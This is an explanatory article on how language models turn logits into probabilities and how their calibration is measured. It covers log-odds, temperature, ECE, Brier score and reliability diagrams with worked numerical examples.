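# Logits, Probabilities and Calibration in Language Models: Reading Confidence on the Log-Odds Scale

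## Logits, probabilities and log-odds

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot uses these probabilities to pick the next piece, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Users seldom see the probabilities, which look like a measure of confidence but are not always a reliable one. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", and "B" had a probability of 0.9, the chance that the answer is right may be close to 90% or far from it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the network computes, and it also helps to be familiar with log-odds, a second scale for probabilities.

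### From text to probabilities

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens match words fairly closely, while words in other languages break into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia). Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which in current models often exceeds 100,000 entries.

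When a user types a question, the software splits it into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The network looks up a vector (a list of several hundred numbers or more) for each token, and its layers transform the vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The final vector at the last position represents the whole text so far. The network multiplies this vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, which gives each possible next token a number called its logit. A logit can be any real number, and the logits need not add up to any fixed total.

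A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the sum of them all, which makes the total one. For a vocabulary of V tokens with logits z_1 to z_V, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where exp(z) means e to the power z. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax keeps the order of the tokens, and it never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

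The software still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, produces generic and repetitive text. Drawing a token at random according to the probabilities gives more variety. But a large vocabulary contains many odd tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that although each is very improbable, together they carry enough probability to turn up regularly and produce weird sentences.

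### Only differences between logits matter

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both exp(z_i) and the sum in the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. The logits 5, 3, 2, 1 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as 105, 103, 102, 101, or as 0, −2, −3, −4. Numbers like exp(1000) are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so softmax code usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them first, which leaves no exponent above zero.

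A single logit therefore has no meaning by itself. If "Paris" has a logit of 17, the model could be almost certain to write "Paris" or almost certain not to, depending on the other logits.

The difference between two logits has an exact meaning. Dividing the formula for p_i by the formula for p_j cancels their shared denominator.

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j), and therefore ln(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j

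The pairwise log-odds of tokens i and j is ln(p_i / p_j). Whatever the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, a lead of 2 makes it 7.4 times as probable, and a lead of 5 makes it about 148 times as probable.

### Log-odds and the word "logit"

Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

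log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even chance has log-odds of 0. Probabilities above one half have positive log-odds and those below have negative ones, symmetrically, so that 0.9 lies at 2.20 and 0.1 at −2.20. The scale has no ends: as p approaches 1 the log-odds grow without limit. To go back from a log-odds value x to a probability one uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

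| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 |

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in the 1830s to describe populations that grow quickly at first and then level off. Berkson (1944), in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, fitted it to death rates at various concentrations of a drug, using a transformation that turned the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The usual method at the time relied on the normal distribution and a unit that Chester Bliss had named the "probit", short for "probability unit". Joseph Berkson, chief statistician at the Mayo Clinic, called his own version the "logit" by analogy. According to Cramer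 (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, colleagues at first derided him for it, and specialists thought the logit somewhat disreputable because it was not based on a natural theory of how tolerance to a drug varies. But it was easier to calculate, and it spread. In the statistical journals that Cramer searched, "logit" had passed "probit" by the early 1970s, and in 1990–94 it appeared in 311 articles, compared with 127 for "probit". During the 1960s several statisticians, mostly unaware of one another, extended the logistic model from two outcomes to many, which produced the function that machine learning now calls softmax.

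The word has had two senses ever since. To a statistician the logit of a probability is its log-odds. To someone who works on language models a logit is the raw score that goes into softmax. The senses meet when there are only two options. Softmax then reduces to

p_1 = exp(z_1) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Fix the second score at zero, and the first score simply is the log-odds of the first option. With three or more options this no longer works, and it is safer to keep "logit" for the raw score and to say "log-odds" for the other thing.

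### Four options

In this example, a model has to answer a question with one of the letters A to D. Their logits are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and for simplicity the example ignores all other tokens. The exponentials of the logits are 148.4, 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 178.6. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the table, which add up to 0.999 because of rounding. The last two columns are used in the discussion of temperature below.

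| Option | Logit | Probability | Log-odds against the rest | Probability at T = 2.5 | Log-odds against the rest at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.831 | 1.59 | 0.512 | 0.05 |
| B | 3 | 0.112 | −2.07 | 0.230 | −1.21 |
| C | 2 | 0.041 | −3.14 | 0.154 | −1.70 |
| D | 1 | 0.015 | −4.17 | 0.103 | −2.16 |

How far ahead is A? Against B alone, the pairwise log-odds are 5 − 3 = 2, or 7.4 to 1. Against B, C and D together the lead is smaller, because the three rivals pool their probability: ln(0.831 / 0.169) = 1.59, or about 4.9 to 1. In terms of logits, the one-against-rest figure is

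z_A − ln(exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)) = 5 − 3.41 = 1.59

This figure measures how likely the model was to answer "A", and it is neither A's logit nor a difference between two logits.

The two kinds of log-odds also respond differently when the list of options changes. If we add an option E with a logit of 5, A's probability drops from 0.831 to 0.454 and its log-odds against the rest drop from 1.59 to −0.19, but its pairwise log-odds against B are still exactly 2. The simplification at the start therefore does less harm than it might seem to. A real model gives some probability to tokens other than the four letters, such as the first word of a full sentence. Leaving those tokens out and rescaling the rest changes each letter's probability but none of the pairwise log-odds.

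### Temperature

Temperature, written T, is the number that every logit is divided by before softmax. The name comes from thermodynamics, where a hot system moves among many states and a cold one settles into a few low-energy states. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, while one above 1 narrows the gaps and flattens it. In the example with "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin show the probability of "all" rising from 0.44 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1. It falls to 0.27 at T = 10, and at T = 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25. Chatbot operators use temperature to set how varied the output is. It is also used to correct overconfident probabilities.

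Dividing all the logits by T also divides the log-odds between any two tokens by T, because those log-odds are the difference between the two logits. At T = 2.5, the four logits become 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The log-odds of A over B fall from 2 to 0.8, and those of A over D fall from 4 to 1.6.

The log-odds of one option against all the rest do not follow this rule. Dividing A's 1.59 by 2.5 gives 0.64, a probability of 0.65, but the actual log-odds at T = 2.5 are 0.05, a probability of 0.51. The difference comes from the sum inside the logarithm. If three rivals each trail A by d, A's log-odds against the rest are d − ln 3 at T = 1 and d/T − ln 3 at any other temperature. Temperature divides the lead d but not ln 3, which depends only on the number of rivals. As T grows, A's log-odds therefore approach −ln 3, or −1.10 (a probability of one quarter), rather than zero (an even chance). The rule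 for pairs holds for one-against-rest log-odds only when there is a single rival.

Dividing the log-odds of "right" by a constant and dividing all the logits by the same constant are different operations when there are more than two possible answers. They are easy to confuse because much of the literature on calibration treats every prediction as simply right or wrong.

### What the scale makes visible

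Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost indistinguishable on a chart that runs from 0 to 1, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2. If both probabilities are accurate, a system that makes a million decisions gets about 10,000 wrong at 0.99 and about 100 wrong at 0.9999. Near 0.5, changes in probability have less effect on the log-odds. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 0.04, whereas going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises them by 0.70 because it halves the number of errors.

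Log-odds also make it easier to combine evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim after seeing a piece of evidence are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.2, and four witnesses support it, each of whom is four times as likely to do so if the claim is true than if it is false. Each witness adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.94 and then 0.98. The last two witnesses change the probability less than the first two, although all four provide equally strong evidence. Adding their contributions is valid only if the witnesses are independent given whether the claim is true. If all four are repeating the same newspaper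 story, they should count as one witness, and adding ln 4 for each would overstate the confidence the evidence supports.

A network can easily produce large log-odds that are hard to check against data. The step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 is 2.3 in log-odds, more than the step from 0.5 to 0.9. But in 10,000 answers we would expect one error at the first level and a tenth of an error at the second, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

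The log-probability, ln p, is often used alongside these two quantities. A token's log-probability equals its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. This denominator is the same for every token in a prediction, so subtracting one token's log-probability from another's gives their pairwise log-odds. Researchers can therefore compute pairwise log-odds from a model's log-probabilities when they don't have access to its logits. For small p, log-probability and log-odds are almost equal, at −4.61 and −4.60 for p = 0.01. They diverge as p approaches 1, where log-probability approaches zero and log-odds increase without limit. From p = 0.99 to p = 0.9999, log-probability rises only from −0.01 to −0.0001, while log-odds rise from 4.60 to 9.21.

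Log-probabilities are convenient for answers longer than one token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs. A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* might give "Charles" a probability of 0.90 and then give "Darwin" 0.98. The log-probabilities, −0.105 and −0.020, add up to about −0.126, which is a probability of 0.88 for the full name. The sum keeps falling as text gets longer. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total log-probability of −21.1, which is a probability of less than one in a billion, even though the text may contain no errors.

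### The stages of training

The logits depend on the network's weights, which developers set in several stages. In pretraining, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, when an early base model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but applies it to example responses to instructions. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback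 (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores responses, then adjust the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on these methods, estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance and costs far less to run. A further stage uses reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the model when a program can verify that its response is right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

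## Measuring calibration, and reading it on the log-odds scale

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 misses the outcome by 0.3 or by 0.7. As Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out, one prediction can match its outcome exactly only if its confidence is 0 or 1. Formally, a model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence c that it gives,

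P(right | confidence = c) = c

where the confidence is the probability of the model's top answer. The definition applies to one set of questions at a time, as Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, stress. A model can be calibrated on trivia and overconfident on mathematics.

Lane also describes two stricter definitions. Class-wise calibration applies the condition to every option, so that "B" is the right answer to 20% of the questions on which the model gives "B" a probability of 0.2. Full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be accurate at once. The stricter definitions matter when an unlikely option is dangerous. A doctor deciding whether to test for a heart attack needs the 5% probability of a heart attack to be accurate, even if indigestion is the top answer at 80%.

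### The reliability diagram and ECE

Real confidences are rarely identical, so researchers group similar ones into bins. For each bin, they compute the mean confidence and the share of answers that are right, then plot the share against the mean in a reliability diagram. A calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the method to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920 to check rain forecasts. Some diagrams place each point at the centre of its bin, which can mislead if the confidences cluster at one end. Lane recommends placing it at the bin's mean confidence.

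The table below describes an invented model that has answered 1,000 questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
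| 0.8–1.0 | 400 | 0.90 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With n_b answers in bin b and N answers in total,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − share right_b|

For the invented model, this is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.105. On average, the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10.5 percentage points.

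ECE ignores the sign of the gaps, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy. For the invented model, this difference is 0.640 − 0.585 = 0.055, so the model is overconfident overall. The difference is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the two lowest bins cancels part of the overconfidence in higher bins.

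### Choices that change the number

Two teams can get different ECEs for the same model on the same questions, for example because they use different numbers of bins. Merging bins lets gaps of opposite sign cancel, so it can lower the ECE but never raise it. With a single bin, the invented model's ECE falls from 0.105 to 0.055. Very narrow bins can make the ECE too high. If every answer had its own bin, a perfectly calibrated model that always gave a confidence of 0.7 would have an ECE of 0.42, because the gap would be 0.3 for the 70% of answers that were right and 0.7 for the 30% that were wrong.

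Small samples inflate the ECE for the same reason. In a bin of 20 answers with a confidence of 0.7, chance produces an average gap of about 0.08 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. With 2,000 answers, the average gap is about 0.008. An ECE of 0.05 on a few hundred questions may therefore be mostly noise. Researchers can check this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their data with replacement and seeing how much the ECE varies.

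Bins can have equal width, such as 0.1 each, or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal-width bins are easier to read, but a model that is usually confident may put most of its answers above 0.9. The lower bins are then almost empty, and the top one mixes confidences of 0.91 and 0.999, whose log-odds are 2.3 and 6.9. Equal-count bins are narrower where answers are concentrated but very wide elsewhere.

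Researchers also have to decide whether to score only the top answer or every option. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, score all four options of each multiple-choice question, which shows how well calibrated a model is on answers it gives low probability. The resulting ECE is not comparable with a top-answer ECE. Suppose a model always gives its top answer 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three, and the top answer is right 75% of the time. The top-answer ECE is 0.15. If the other three options are equally often right, each has a probability of 0.033 and is right 8.3% of the time, a gap of 0.05. Averaging over all four options gives (0.15 + 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.075, half the top-answer ECE for the same predictions. Mean confidence minus accuracy can't detect miscalibration when all four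 options are scored, because the four probabilities add up to one and exactly one option is right, so both averages are 0.25 and the difference is always zero.

Even without bins or small samples, a tiny change in a model's confidences can cause a large change in its ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is zero. If the confidence rises to 0.501 for every right answer and falls to 0.499 for every wrong one, the answers at 0.501 are all right and those at 0.499 are all wrong, so the exact ECE jumps to 0.499.

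Błasiok and Nakkiran designed SmoothECE to avoid such jumps. It replaces bins with a weighted average of outcome minus confidence around each point on the scale, using a bell-shaped curve of width σ to give the nearest answers the most weight. The sizes of these local averages, weighted by how many answers lie nearby, add up to an overall error that shrinks as σ grows. SmoothECE is the value at which this error equals σ, so users don't have to choose a width by hand. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d is the true distance to calibration, meaning the smallest average change in the confidences that would make them perfectly calibrated. In one of their examples, the ordinary ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and SmoothECE was 0.138.

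In practice, binned ECE may be less fragile than the theory suggests. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths predictions on the logit scale instead of binning them, and finds that ordinary binned ECE stays close to the smoothed value. Bins are also the natural choice when a forecaster uses only a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of Finnish rain forecasts, which are in multiples of 10%. A language model that writes its confidence as a round number produces similar data.

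Accuracy limits how large an overconfident model's ECE can be. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the ECE is at most 1 minus the accuracy. The maximum is 0.10 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.60 for one that is right 40% of the time. An ECE of 0.08 is close to the worst possible result for the first model and fairly good for the second. Nakkiran and colleagues draw this limit on their charts of calibration error against accuracy. Apart from this limit, they find little relation between calibration error and accuracy among overconfident models. A fall in ECE after further training may therefore reflect only an increase in accuracy.

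### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A confidence of 0.9 gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always giving 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes. When researchers score four options separately, the equivalent baseline gives each option a probability of one quarter and scores 0.1875. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between studies that calculate them the same way.

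Log loss applies the pretraining loss to whether an answer is right. At confidence p, the loss is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. When confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the Brier score rises from 0.98 to almost exactly 1, while the log loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2. These log losses are nearly the log-odds of the two confidences, because a wrong answer with log-odds x has a loss of ln(1 + exp(x)), which is close to x when x is large. The penalty for a confident mistake is therefore about equal to its distance from zero on the log-odds scale, and it has no upper limit.

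With either score, a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of being right is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. Statisticians call scores with this property strictly proper. ECE is not strictly proper, since a forecaster can bring it to zero by always reporting the overall accuracy.

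AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For the invented model it is 0.68. Any change that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC the same, so halving them all would ruin the calibration but keep AUROC at 0.68.

All these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong, which is simple for multiple-choice questions but not for free text. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) scored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by their overlap with reference answers, and varied how much overlap an answer needed to count as right. The probability of the text had a lower AUROC than other signs of uncertainty when this threshold was below 0.2, but the highest when it was above 0.8. Huang and colleagues found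 no principled way to choose the threshold.

### Calibration against discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can have discrimination without calibration, or the reverse. The table compares the invented model with two extreme forecasters who judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 585 are right. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.585, and the other gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Each distinct confidence has its own bin.

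| Forecaster | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 0.105 | 0.68 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.230 |
| Always 0.585 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.391 | 1.00 | 0.271 | 0.243 | 0.271 |

The forecaster who always gives 0.585 is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The forecaster who gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.8 to wrong ones has the worst Brier score, but anyone who knew this pattern could pick out every wrong answer. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0 would make these forecasts perfect, whereas no relabelling of a constant forecast could separate right answers from wrong ones.

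The reliability and resolution columns come from a decomposition of the Brier score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and share right, Σ (n_b / N)(confidence_b − share right_b)². Despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's share right and the overall accuracy, Σ (n_b / N)(share right_b − accuracy)². Higher is better.
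- Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is the same for everyone who judges the same answers. In this case it is 0.585 × 0.415 = 0.243.

For the invented model, the decomposition gives 0.014 − 0.027 + 0.243 = 0.230. Perfect recalibration would remove the 0.014 and lower the score to 0.216. Any further improvement would require better discrimination. The decomposition is exact only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence, and with real data it depends on the choice of bins, as ECE does.

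Confusing the two properties has practical consequences. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, both tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011, 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected only 110. Language models can show the same mismatch. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading models ranked biological hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those from always predicting 0.5.

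A reliability diagram alone can hide poor discrimination, because a model whose confidences all lie near its overall accuracy produces a single point on the diagonal. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) argues for showing sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are, on the same plot. At the least, a diagram should include a histogram of the confidences.

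### The diagram with both axes in log-odds

Converting both axes of a reliability diagram to log-odds spreads out the confidences near 0 and 1, and it often simplifies the shape of the curve as well. These are the five points of the invented model:

| Confidence | Share right | Log-odds of confidence | Log-odds of share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | −2.20 | −1.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
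| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

On the probability scale the points form a slight curve. In log-odds they lie almost exactly on a straight line through zero, and each value in the last column is about half the one beside it. Two numbers are enough to describe such a line, which is the linear log-odds map:

true log-odds = a × reported log-odds + b

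*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the equivalent formula in probabilities. With p for the reported probability,

true probability = exp(b) × p^a / (exp(b) × p^a + (1 − p)^a)

In terms of odds, the map raises the reported odds to the power a and multiplies the result by exp(b). A calibrated model has a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the true odds are the square root of the reported odds. A reported probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, so the true odds are 3 to 1 and the true probability is 0.75. The next table compares this slope error with a pure intercept error.

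| Reported | True if a = 0.5, b = 0 | True if a = 1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.9997 |

A slope below 1 means that the reported probabilities are too extreme in both directions. The error in the odds is small near 0.5 and large near 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.5, a reported 0.9999 corresponds to a true probability of 0.99, so errors are a hundred times as frequent as reported. A slope above 1 means that the reported probabilities are not extreme enough. A negative intercept means that they are too high throughout. With b = −1, the true odds are always 0.37 times the reported odds, which changes the probability most in the middle of the scale. At a reported probability of 0.9, a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1 produce almost the same error, so measurements at that level alone could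 not distinguish them.

An intercept of zero does not rule out overconfidence on average. If the slope a is 0.5, the intercept b is 0 and all of a model's confidences are above 0.5, they are all too high. Some statisticians therefore estimate the intercept separately with the slope fixed at 1, so that it measures overall over- or underestimation. Anyone comparing published intercepts has to check which version each one is. Van Calster and colleagues report a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 for a model of coronary artery disease on new patients in Innsbruck, and conclude that its predictions were too high and too extreme.

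On questions with several options, a negative intercept can arise without any separate bias. Suppose all of a model's logits are T times too large and the top answer has three equally likely rivals. By the temperature formulas given earlier, if its reported log-odds are d − ln 3, its true log-odds are d/T − ln 3. Substituting one into the other gives a line with slope 1/T and intercept −(1 − 1/T) × ln 3. For T = 2, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is −0.55, so a reported probability of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 0.63, rather than the 0.75 that the slope alone would give. The intercept comes entirely from the number of rivals. If the rivals are unequal, the relation may not be a single line. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) extends the map to more than two classes and adds a statistical test of calibration.

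If the curve bends, no single slope and intercept describe the model. Errors in the answer key would be one common cause. If 2% of a model's correct answers are marked wrong, its measured accuracy cannot exceed 0.98, so the curve flattens at log-odds of about 3.9 even as confidence keeps rising. A straight line fitted to such data would have too low a slope in the middle and miss the plateau at the end. Van Calster and colleagues warn that even a fitted slope of 1 and intercept of 0 do not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal, because deviations in different regions can offset each other. Plotting the points as well as the line is therefore safer.

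The ends of the plot also need far more data than the middle. With 1,000 answers in a bin, the standard error of the measured log-odds is about 0.06 if half of them are right and 0.32 if 99% are. A bin with no wrong answers has infinite log-odds, so it can't be plotted. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise curve. They consider it defensible to estimate only the slope and intercept in small data sets.

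Igoe and colleagues applied the same idea to changes of belief. They showed models one experimental result at a time and compared each change in reported log-odds with the change the outcomes justified. A slope below 1 here means a model overreacts to evidence, and the models they tested often overreacted.

### Straight lines in human judgment

Psychologists used this map long before anyone applied it to language models. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, found that people distort probability and frequency in similar ways across tasks in perception, action and cognition, and described these distortions as approximately linear in log-odds. People typically overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones.

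*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the map to diagnose human miscalibration. 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Their initial slopes averaged about 0.28, and at that slope a reported 0.9 corresponds to a calibrated probability of roughly 0.65. Some participants then practised with an accurate but underconfident AI, and their average slope rose to 0.55 on a later test without the AI. Participants who saw a well-calibrated, more certain version of the same AI did not improve.

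The two results seem to conflict, since Zhang and Maloney's typical subject is too moderate and the novices were too extreme. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, and part may come from the choice of axes. Zhang and Maloney put the true probability on the horizontal axis and the reported probability on the vertical axis, while calibration research does the reverse. Without noise, swapping the axes would turn a slope of 0.5 into a slope of 2. But random error in people's reports can pull the slope towards zero when the report is on the horizontal axis, so it isn't safe to convert a published slope by taking its reciprocal.

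*The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, a later paper from Zhang's own laboratory, proposes a bounded log-odds model, in which the mind represents only a limited range of log-odds. Under that model, the straight line is an approximation that fails towards the extremes. A curve with two adjustable parameters can also fit many smooth, increasing relations quite well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. A pattern in human judgment may not hold for language models either, and confident models place many of their answers at the extremes, where the human pattern seems to break down.

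## Why pretraining tends to give calibrated probabilities

Pretraining optimizes a base model only for next-token loss, with no separate objective for calibration. This loss rewards accurate probabilities, and base models are well calibrated in many tests, but the link between these two facts is less direct than it looks.

### The loss is lowest at the true frequency

Suppose that only two tokens can follow a certain text, and that the first one follows in a share q of cases. If a model gives the first token a probability of p, its expected loss is

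L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at p = q. The slope is simpler on the log-odds scale. With x for the log-odds of p,

dL/dx = p − q

Training moves the log-odds against this slope. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to something that happens 70% of the time, training pushes the log-odds down in proportion to the excess of 0.2, until the excess is gone. The table shows the expected loss for q = 0.7.

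| Model's probability p | Expected loss | Slope in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.632 | −0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.29 |

The same holds for a full vocabulary. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the average loss into two parts. The irreducible part comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and even a perfect predictor would incur it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if the two match in every context.

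### Why a low loss is not enough

No real network reaches that minimum, because its size, training data and training time are all limited. Above the minimum, a model with a lower loss can be worse calibrated. Suppose a token follows 90% of the time in half of all contexts and 50% of the time in the other half, so the lowest possible loss is 0.509. Model A can't distinguish the two kinds of context and always gives the token a probability of 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, and its loss is 0.611. Model B can distinguish them, and gives 0.98 in the first kind and 0.5 in the second. Its loss is lower, at 0.551, even though its 98% predictions come true only 90% of the time.

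Model B is easier to improve than Model A. Model A would have to learn to distinguish the contexts, which may take knowledge or capacity it doesn't have. Model B only has to replace 0.98 with 0.9 wherever it occurs. If training has already made much harder improvements, it should have made this one too.

This is the argument from local loss optimality. A model is locally loss-optimal for a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. Such a model can still be far from the best possible predictor, as model A is, because the condition rules out only the errors that one of the adjustments could fix.

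### From tokens to meanings

A base model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Even if every next-token probability is calibrated, the model's overall confidence in Paris may not be. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when it should be calibrated.

Measuring a model's semantic confidence starts with grouping all possible answers by meaning, much as semantic entropy does. Each group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it. The model's semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely group, and the model counts as right if the reference answer belongs to that group.

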